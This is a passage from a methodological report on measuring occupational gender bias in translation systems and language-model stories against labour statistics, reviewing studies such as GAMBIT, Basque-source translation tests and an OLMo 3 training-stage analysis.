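| 0.012 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| 0.200 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first two results are significant under Holm's method, and the first three are under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for choosing which occupations to investigate, while Holm's method is better for publicly naming occupations in which a system is biased. Either correction has to cover every occupation tested, not just those in the published table.

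#### Showing that a model matches

Finding no significant gap doesn't show that a model matches the workforce, because the test may be too small to detect one. Watson and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead. The tester decides in advance how large a gap is acceptable, and concludes that the model matches only if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies within that margin.

With a standard error of 6.2 points, as in the earlier example, the 90% interval extends 10.2 points on either side of the estimated gap, so a test with a margin of 10 points could not show a match even if that gap were zero. The tester would need more texts or a larger survey sample.

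The margin should be in percentage points. Watson and colleagues use ratios from 0.80 to 1.25 as a demonstration, borrowing the lower limit from a US guideline on hiring, but they stress that each application needs its own margin. For an occupation with 90% women, those ratios would allow a masculine rate of 8% to 12.5% and a feminine rate of 72% to 100%. A model whose output was 80% feminine would pass the test on the feminine rate but fail the test on the masculine rate.

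### Gender-neutral outputs

Some outputs avoid gender, for example by using "they" in English or a noun with the same form for women and men. The survey has no matching category, so the tester has to decide what to do with them. The table shows 100 outputs from each of two systems for an occupation in which 45% of workers are women.

| System | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | Feminine share without neutral outputs | Bounds |
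|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 15 | 15 | 18% | 15% to 30% |
| B | 9 | 1 | 90 | 10% | 1% to 91% |

The most common method is to exclude outputs with no clear gender. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues left out neutral translations, which made up less than 15% of the total on average, and the OLMo 3 study left out stories with no clear gender when it calculated its odds ratios. This works well enough for system A, but it makes system B look worse than A, even though B assigned a gender only ten times, compared with A's 85.

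The lower bound on the feminine rate counts every neutral output as masculine, and the upper bound counts every one as feminine. System A's upper bound is 30%, so it produces too few feminine outputs however the tester counts the neutral ones. For system B, the reference lies between the bounds, so the tester can't tell whether it would produce too many or too few feminine outputs if none were neutral.

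Testers should always report the percentage of neutral outputs for each occupation beside the gap for the gendered ones, because neutral wording may be what a developer wants. Reporting neutral outputs separately can also reveal a pattern that excluding them would hide, such as a system that uses neutral wording for doctors but describes every nurse as a woman.

Adding a neutral share to the reference is a bad solution, because no survey provides one. When Wang and Russakovsky added "they" as an equal third pronoun, FitBERT's score fell by a third even though its outputs had not changed.

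Testers should also distinguish neutral wording from outputs that their software failed to label. In the OLMo 3 study, 15.9% of the stories with a stated gender were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns, although other clues could reveal the character's gender.

A simple rule is to use exclusion for the main figure when the bounds lead to the same conclusion. When they don't, the tester should report the bounds and draw no conclusion about the direction of the bias.

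### Weighting occupations in an overall score

An overall score can count every occupation equally or in proportion to its workers. In the main example, the choice removes almost the whole average gap:

| Weighting | Average gap | Average absolute gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | −8.5 points | 13.0 points |
| By employment | +0.1 points | 10.7 points |

Secretaries are 60% of the workers, so their gap of +9 points offsets the shortage of women in the other three occupations. The absolute gap changes much less, which is another reason to report it.

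Equal weights show how the model treats a typical occupation, while employment weights show how it treats a typical worker. For translation, employment weights are usually better for the main score, because large occupations probably appear in more of the texts that people translate. Equal weights are better for finding stereotypes, because small occupations hardly count under employment weights. Pooling all the outputs weights each occupation by the number of texts about it. If every unit group has the same number of texts, a minor group with five unit groups counts five times as much as a minor group with one.

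Averaging GRAPE scores can give contradictory results. With equal weights, the four feminine scores in the main example average −0.39 and the four masculine scores average −0.01, which would mean that the model produces too few women and too few men. This happens because each score has a different denominator. The tester should instead average the rates and the shares first, then calculate GRAPE from those averages. In the example, the average feminine rate is 42.5% and the average women's share is 51%, which gives −0.17 for feminine outputs and +0.17 for masculine outputs.

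## What comparisons with labour statistics have found

Studies have found that translation systems usually choose masculine forms at a higher rate than men's share of the workforce. Language models that write English stories about workers often include a higher proportion of women than labour statistics report. The evidence on translation is more complete, because one test covers every occupation in ISCO-08.

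### Translation into French and Greek

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues built that test, called GAMBIT, from 9,805 English texts about gender-ambiguous workers. They first searched more than 250,000 existing texts but found usable examples for only 43 of the 436 unit groups, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, write texts about every unit group in five formats: stories, news reports, statements, conversations and presentations. Experts in gender studies, social policy and sociology discarded any text that was not fluent or that revealed the worker's gender.

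Six systems translated the texts into French and Greek. Four were translation systems: Google Translate, M2M100 and two sizes of NLLB. The other two, EuroLLM and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were language models that the researchers prompted to translate.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also read the translations and listed each occupation with the words used for it, a definition and a gender label of masculine, feminine or not clear. Software then discarded occupations that did not appear in the text or whose definitions did not resemble an ISCO-08 entry. On 29,415 texts per language with known genders, this procedure identified both the occupation and the gender correctly 98.3% of the time in French and 99.5% in Greek. Accuracy on the translations may be lower, because the same model wrote the test texts, and clumsy translations by a weaker system could be harder to label. Even so, a few percentage points of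 error could not produce results as one-sided as the ones below.

The researchers don't explain how they combined the EU-LFS data from 2011 to 2023 into their labour reference. They could have pooled all the records or averaged the thirteen yearly shares, and the two methods give different results if the sample size changed over time. The difference is probably small for most occupations.

The table gives the GRAPE scores, which measure the relative difference between a system's rate and the reference rate. In each cell, the first figure is for French and the second for Greek.

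| System | Masculine, parity reference | Masculine, labour reference | Feminine, labour reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-600M | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.67 | −0.91 / −0.90 |
| NLLB-1.3B | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.38 | −0.65 / −0.51 |
| M2M100 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.71 | −0.94 / −0.95 |
| EuroLLM | 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.56 | −0.85 / −0.75 |
| Google Translate | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.89 / 0.72 | −0.92 / −0.97 |
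| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.67 | −0.86 / −0.90 |

A masculine score of 0.92 against parity means 96% of the gendered translations were masculine. By this calculation, masculine rates ranged from 79% for NLLB-1.3B to about 98% for Google Translate, both in Greek.

The labour scores are lower in Greek than in French for every system, but this doesn't mean that the Greek translations were less masculine. Google Translate used the masculine more often in Greek than in French, yet its masculine labour score was 0.72 in Greek and 0.89 in French, because the Greek reference contains more men.

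#### The reference behind the overall scores

The two masculine scores for a system also reveal the overall share of men in the reference:

men's share in the reference = masculine share of translations / (1 + masculine labour score)

For NLLB-600M, this gives 0.96 / 1.88, or 51%, in French and 0.955 / 1.67, or 57%, in Greek. The other five systems give almost the same figures.

These figures are close to men's shares of all employment in France and Greece, which suggests that the reference weights each occupation by its number of workers. But GAMBIT has about 22 texts for every unit group, so the test gives rare and common occupations equal weight. The overall reference should use the same weights as the test.

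An invented example shows the effect of using different weights. Suppose one occupation has 600,000 workers, 80% of them women, and four others have 100,000 workers each, 20% of them women. Women are 56% of the workers, but the average of the five occupations' shares of women is 32%. If each occupation had the same number of texts, a system that matched every occupation's gender split exactly would produce 68% masculine forms. Because men are 44% of the workers, the system's masculine GRAPE score would be +0.55, even though it had no bias relative to the workforce in any occupation.

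The published scores don't prove this happened, since an average that counts every occupation equally could also have come to 51% in France and 57% in Greece. But equal weights would probably produce a reference with more men, because ISCO-08 has many small unit groups for crafts and machine operation, in which most workers are men.

If the equally weighted French reference were 65% men, NLLB-600M's masculine score would fall from 0.88 to 0.48, and its gap from 45 percentage points to 31. The gap would disappear only if the average occupation were 96% male. The finding that translations are too masculine therefore holds, but the claim that most systems use masculine forms nearly twice as often as expected from workforce data is much less certain.

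#### One gender per occupation

The systems rarely varied their choice of gender within an occupation, which the overall scores do not show. On average, a system gave the same gender to more than 80% of the translations in 374 of the 436 unit groups. Only about 30 unit groups had a masculine share between 30% and 70%.

One of the twelve counts behind that average is probably a misprint. For Google Translate in French, the paper lists 321 unit groups in which one gender had more than 80% of the translations, and 6 in the balanced range. That would leave 109 in which one gender had between 70% and 80%. If every unit group counted equally, at most 95% of the French translations could be masculine, but the system's overall score implies 96%. If the correct count is 421, the average rises from 374 to 382.

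NLLB-1.3B was the least rigid system, with more than 90 balanced unit groups in each language. It was also the least consistent between languages. The correlation between its French and Greek outputs was 0.48, compared with 0.71 to 0.89 for the other systems.

The systems didn't simply assign each occupation its majority gender, although that would also have produced one gender per occupation. Most of them made French secretaries masculine, for example. Only a small group of occupations, including nurses, midwives and cleaning supervisors, consistently came out feminine. Judges, visual artists and secondary school teachers were mostly masculine.

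#### Stereotypes or the workforce

To find out what the gender in the translations reflected, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues used Shinar's stereotype ratings of 129 occupations, published in the United States in 1975. They matched the occupations to 97 unit groups and classed most of the groups as stereotypically masculine, neutral or feminine. For neutral occupations, between 84% and almost 100% of translations were masculine, depending on the system and language. For feminine occupations, the range was 39% to 73%. The systems therefore appear to use the masculine by default and depart from it only when an occupation has a strong feminine stereotype.

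The researchers also compared the outputs with both the ratings and the labour statistics across 59 minor groups. The table shows the correlations.

| System | French, labour | French, stereotypes | Greek, labour | Greek, stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-600M | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| NLLB-1.3B | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| M2M100 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| EuroLLM | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
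| Google Translate | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The correlation with stereotypes is higher in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other. The researchers conclude that the systems follow stereotypes more closely than they follow the workforce. Farkas and Németh reached the same conclusion about translation from Hungarian into English.

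The evidence for this is weaker than eleven out of twelve suggests. The average difference is only 0.06, while a single correlation of 0.50 across 59 groups has a 95% interval of about 0.28 to 0.67. The twelve comparisons are also not independent, because they use the same ratings and occupations.

Sampling error in the survey could also explain part of the difference, because an imprecise reference lowers a correlation. The difference averages 0.04 in French and 0.09 in Greek, and Greece has the smaller survey sample. A tester could check this by recalculating the correlations with only the largest occupations, for which the estimates of women's shares are most precise.

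### Translation from Basque

*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* tested newer systems, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers began with English sentences from Winogender and WinoBias, in which a pronoun shows one worker's gender. Basque has no gendered pronouns, so translating the sentences into Basque removed this clue. After correcting the translations by hand, adapting details such as emergency numbers and deleting duplicates, they had 1,827 sentences. Their glossary covered 78 occupations.

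Fifteen systems translated the sentences into Spanish, and fourteen of them also translated into French. All of them favoured masculine forms. The correlations with Basque labour statistics were weak to moderate:

| System | Into Spanish | Into French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.487 | 0.424 |
| NLLB-200-3.3B | 0.440 | 0.430 |
| Latxa 70B | 0.409 | 0.352 |
| Google Translate | 0.390 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.215 | 0.254 |
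| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.191 | 0.166 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.158 |

With 78 occupations, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.20 to 0.57, so the ranking of the top systems is not very reliable. The comparison between Latxa and Llama is more informative, because Latxa is a version of Llama with further training in Basque. The correlation was higher for Latxa at both model sizes and in both target languages. The extra training seems to have helped the models distinguish between occupations, although they still used the masculine too often.

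#### Whom do the Basque figures count?

The labour figures come from Lanbide, the Basque public employment service, for July 2025. The researchers call them employment statistics but don't say whether they cover people in work, registered job seekers or newly signed contracts. Only figures for people in work would be a labour reference in the usual sense.

The distinction can change women's share considerably. If 90% of the people in an occupation are women, and 5% of the women and 10% of the men are looking for work, women make up only 82% of the job seekers. Errors like this could lower or raise the correlations, but they are unlikely to explain the largest gaps, such as the one for housekeepers.

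#### Errors in the scores

The published scores for individual occupations also need checking. Women are 86.8% of cashiers in the Lanbide figures, so the highest possible masculine GRAPE score is 1/0.132 − 1, or about 6.6. The study reports 6.6 for French, so practically every translation was masculine. It reports 6.9 for Spanish, which exceeds the maximum, so either that score or the women's share must be wrong.

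Some of the rare feminine scores reflect mistranslations. *Ertzain* means a Basque police officer, but one system often translated it as *la Ertzaintza*, the name of the police force, which is grammatically feminine. This gave police officers a feminine score of 3.09, even though those translations didn't describe any officer as a woman. Most of the ten feminine scores above 1 came from mistranslations or ambiguous words. Nurses were the only occupation that several systems consistently translated as feminine, and their feminine scores, 0.18 in Spanish and 0.16 in French, were close to the reference.

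### Bias in the scoring of translations

Developers often compare translations using quality estimation metrics, which score a translation without comparing it to a human one. If a metric scores masculine forms higher, developers who select translations by score will end up with more masculine forms, even if their systems also produce feminine ones.

Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues created *GAMBIT+* (2025) to test these translation metrics for gender bias. The test doesn't need labour statistics as a reference. If a source sentence leaves a worker's gender ambiguous, two translations that differ only in that gender are equally faithful and should receive the same score. This applies to every occupation, so a metric that favours male plumbers and female nurses is biased in this test, even though most plumbers are men and most nurses are women.

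### Stories about workers

Language models often produce the opposite imbalance when they write stories in English. Spillner (2024), in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, asked ChatGPT for stories about a day in the life of workers in 66 occupations. Of the 2,102 stories, 66% had a female main character. Doctors, scientists and attorneys were mostly women, while many manual workers were still men.

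Chen, Zhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025). A summary on the website OwnYourAI, apparently of this study, covers ten language models and 106 occupations. Women made up between 65% and just over 80% of the characters, depending on the model, but the ranking of occupations still followed stereotypes.

#### How training changed OLMo 3

Tests of finished models can't show when the preference for women arises, so *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* compared four versions of OLMo 3 saved at successive stages of training. Each version wrote 2,400 stories about workers whose gender the prompt did not specify.

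The share of women among the characters was higher than in US labour statistics, except in the most male-dominated occupations. The table compares each later version with the base model, which was trained only to continue text. The last column applies the odds ratio to an occupation in which half of the base model's characters were women.

| Latest training stage | Odds ratio for a female character | 95% interval | Women, if 50% before |
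|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| Learning from preferred answers | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| Practising tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

All three later versions clearly produced more women than the base model. The increase from one later version to the next is less certain because their intervals overlap widely. The jump from the base model could also be partly due to the prompts, since the later versions were instructed to write a story, while the base model was given a first-person introduction and the story's opening words to continue.

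The examples used for the first of these stages don't explain the increase. They mostly presented the 15 occupations as male, and they contained only 7.7% more female words, such as "she" and "mother", than male words.

#### Which occupations, and which workers?

The choice of occupations could have exaggerated the preference for women. The researchers began with 284 job titles, removed those that were not ordinary jobs, and kept the 84 that appeared at least 500 times in the example answers. They then used US statistics and a preliminary test of the model to choose 15. The 15 included occupations with mostly male workers but mostly female characters, but the researchers describe no group with the reverse pattern.

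They acknowledge this problem and checked all 84 titles with the base model. It produced a higher share of women than the US workforce has for nearly every title, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the final 15 titles, although the average size of the gap might.

The prompts also limit the comparison. Half of the characters in each occupation had attended university, so doctors without a university education counted as much as doctors with one. Having attended university doubled the odds that a character was a woman. A different mix of education levels would therefore have changed the gap, but not the US figures.

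The prompts also included an instruction to fill in missing details, with gender as an example. This may have made gender more prominent than it would be in an ordinary request for a story, which doesn't mention it.

Konstantina Timoleon's master's thesis at ETH Zurich, *A Tale as Old as Time* (2025), ran a related test using Swiss labour statistics. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* reports that the thesis found too many female characters in stories by both commercial and open models. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to OLMo 3 or to the US reference. However, the two studies had similar designs, so they could share weaknesses.

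### Beliefs and generated media in four countries

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, a study led by World Bank researchers, found that LLMs overrepresent men. The researchers asked 695 adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States whether men or women in their country more often perform each of 22 roles, made up of 12 occupations and 10 domestic activities such as caring for the elderly.

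The researchers compared the answers about occupations with labour statistics where they could find them:

| Comparison | Occupations | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 0.95 | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| India, all occupations | 12 | 0.42 | −0.20 to 0.80 |
| India, formal sector | 5 | 0.89 | 0.04 to 0.99 |

The US respondents ranked the occupations very accurately, although there were only 30 of them. In India, most of the disagreement concerned informal work. The researchers attribute this to official surveys missing many women in informal jobs. If they are right, the respondents may have been closer to the truth than the statistics. Another possible reason is that the researchers recruited respondents through Facebook, which over-represents younger, urban and more educated people. The Indian intervals are too wide to settle the question.

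#### Direct questions and invented characters

The study then tested eight language models, including GPT-5.1. When the researchers asked directly who performs each role, the five general-purpose models' answers had an average correlation of 0.81 with the local survey. When they asked for a video, podcast, film or image featuring someone in the role, without mentioning gender, the results shifted towards men.

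The average shift was −0.72 (95% interval −1.10 to −0.34) on a scale from −2 for men to +2 for women. For the five general-purpose models, this corresponds to a rise in the men's share from about 44% to 66%. The largest change was for "cook", where the men's share rose from 16% to 79%. The researchers point out that men make up about 75% of characters in film and television, so the models may have learned the imbalance from human-made media.

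These percentages are approximate because the researchers had to convert answers such as "most often men" into numbers. They also combine occupations with domestic activities, which have no reference figures in labour statistics. So the result is good evidence that the characters a model writes can differ from its stated beliefs, but it doesn't measure how far the model's output differs from the actual workforce.

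#### Asking for realism

The researchers also tried instructing the models to match the actual demographics of people in the role, which is close to asking them to follow a labour reference. This didn't reliably bring the results closer to the survey. Across the models, the change in the correlation ranged from −0.19 to +0.01.

Asking for balanced representation had a larger effect, but it made almost every model overrepresent women compared with the survey. For GPT-5.1, the correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22, meaning that the model tended to put women in roles that respondents associated with men, and vice versa.

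### Why translation and stories differ

The opposite results could come from differences in the tasks, languages or occupations that researchers chose. The evidence is strongest for tasks, because the same model can favour men in one task and women in another.

#### The task

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Döll, Döhring and Müller, 2024) tests four models on the same 45 occupations in four English tasks and compares the results with the US workforce. The tasks were to fill in a hidden pronoun, complete a sentence with a pronoun, choose the more likely of two sentences that differed only in the pronoun, and suggest first names for workers.

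The researchers fitted a line to the results for each model and task. The table gives the share of female outputs, estimated from each line, for an occupation in which half of the workers are women.

| Model | Hidden pronoun | Sentence completion | Choice of sentence | First names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20% | 25% | 77% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 40% | 85% | 37% |
| PaLM 2 | 40% | 43% | 76% | 43% |
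| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 29% | 35% | 70% | 46% |

Every model favoured men in three tasks and women in the fourth. Changing the task shifted a model's result by 36 to 57 percentage points, while changing the model within a task shifted it by at most 20. The language, occupations and reference were the same in every task, so they can't explain the reversal. These models are old, and newer ones may respond differently, but the result shows that it is risky to call a model biased towards one gender on the basis of a single task.

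One possible explanation is that models produce more women when a prompt draws attention to gender. The choice between two sentences, the OLMo 3 prompts and the direct questions in the four-country study all do this. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT also favoured women in Spillner's test, where the prompt didn't mention gender.

In a study described by the University of Washington (2026), language models wrote English stories about talking animals that largely lacked female characters, so asking for a story in English is not enough to produce many women either. Models may have learned to write about women at work in particular, perhaps because developers and the people who rate answers pay more attention to occupational stereotypes. None of these studies tested that idea directly.

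#### The language

Grammatical convention probably explains part of the masculine preference in translation. In French, Spanish and Greek, writers often use the masculine for someone whose gender they don't know, so a masculine translation of "doctor" doesn't necessarily mean that the doctor is a man. A character called Sarah is clearly a woman, so translation tests and tests that use named characters don't measure exactly the same choice. A reader may still picture a man when the translation is masculine.

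This convention can't explain everything. In the tests by Farkas and Németh, Google Translate used "he" too often when translating into English. The results of the four-country study are also hard to explain by grammar. Compared with English prompts about the same countries, the shift towards men was much larger in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but no larger in Hausa. If grammar were the main cause, the two Nigerian languages should have shown the opposite pattern, because Hausa has masculine and feminine nouns and Yoruba has no grammatical gender.

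*Cross-Lingual Gender Bias in LLMs through Workplace Scenario Simulations* (2025) comes closer to separating language from task, because its models wrote new text in languages with grammatical gender. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini produced 4,050 workplace dialogues in French, German and Russian from English prompts that referred to the employee as "they". The researchers used US and EU-LFS data to select 10 male-dominated, 10 balanced and 10 female-dominated occupations. In the dialogues, 60% of the gendered words were masculine.

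The 60% figure is far below the masculine rates in GAMBIT, where even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's French translations were about 93% masculine. The difference suggests that the task matters even when the output language has grammatical gender. But the dialogue study's software counted gendered words, including articles and pronouns, rather than workers. In French, the *un* in *un projet* (a project) and the *il* in *il y a* (there is) are masculine but don't refer to a person. The researchers assumed that virtually all the gendered words referred to the employee, which seems unlikely, so the 60% figure is too unreliable to show what share of employees the models portrayed as men.

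#### The occupations

The choice of occupations affects the average result, but it can't explain why different tests give opposite results for the same job. Most translation systems made French secretaries masculine, even though most secretaries are women. In the OLMo 3 stories, however, secretaries were the most likely of the 15 occupations to be women, with odds 8.2 times those of artists.

Results from story generation and translation tests are more similar in how they rank occupations by gender than in the overall proportion of women. Nursing is among the most feminine occupations in both. Carpenters had the lowest odds of being women in the OLMo 3 stories, and translation systems consistently used masculine forms for house builders.

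#### Newer models

Another possible explanation is that several of the translation systems are older than the models in the story tests. However, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet also favoured masculine forms when translating from Basque. General language models can therefore default to the masculine in translation, even though they often favour women in English stories, as in the chief executive test by Zheng and colleagues.

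GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both date from 2025, so these results may not hold for current models. A tester could separate the effects of task and language by having a current model translate ambiguous English texts into French, write stories in French and write stories in English, all with the same occupations. Language would be the more likely cause if the French stories were as masculine as the translations, and task would be if they contained as many women as the English stories.
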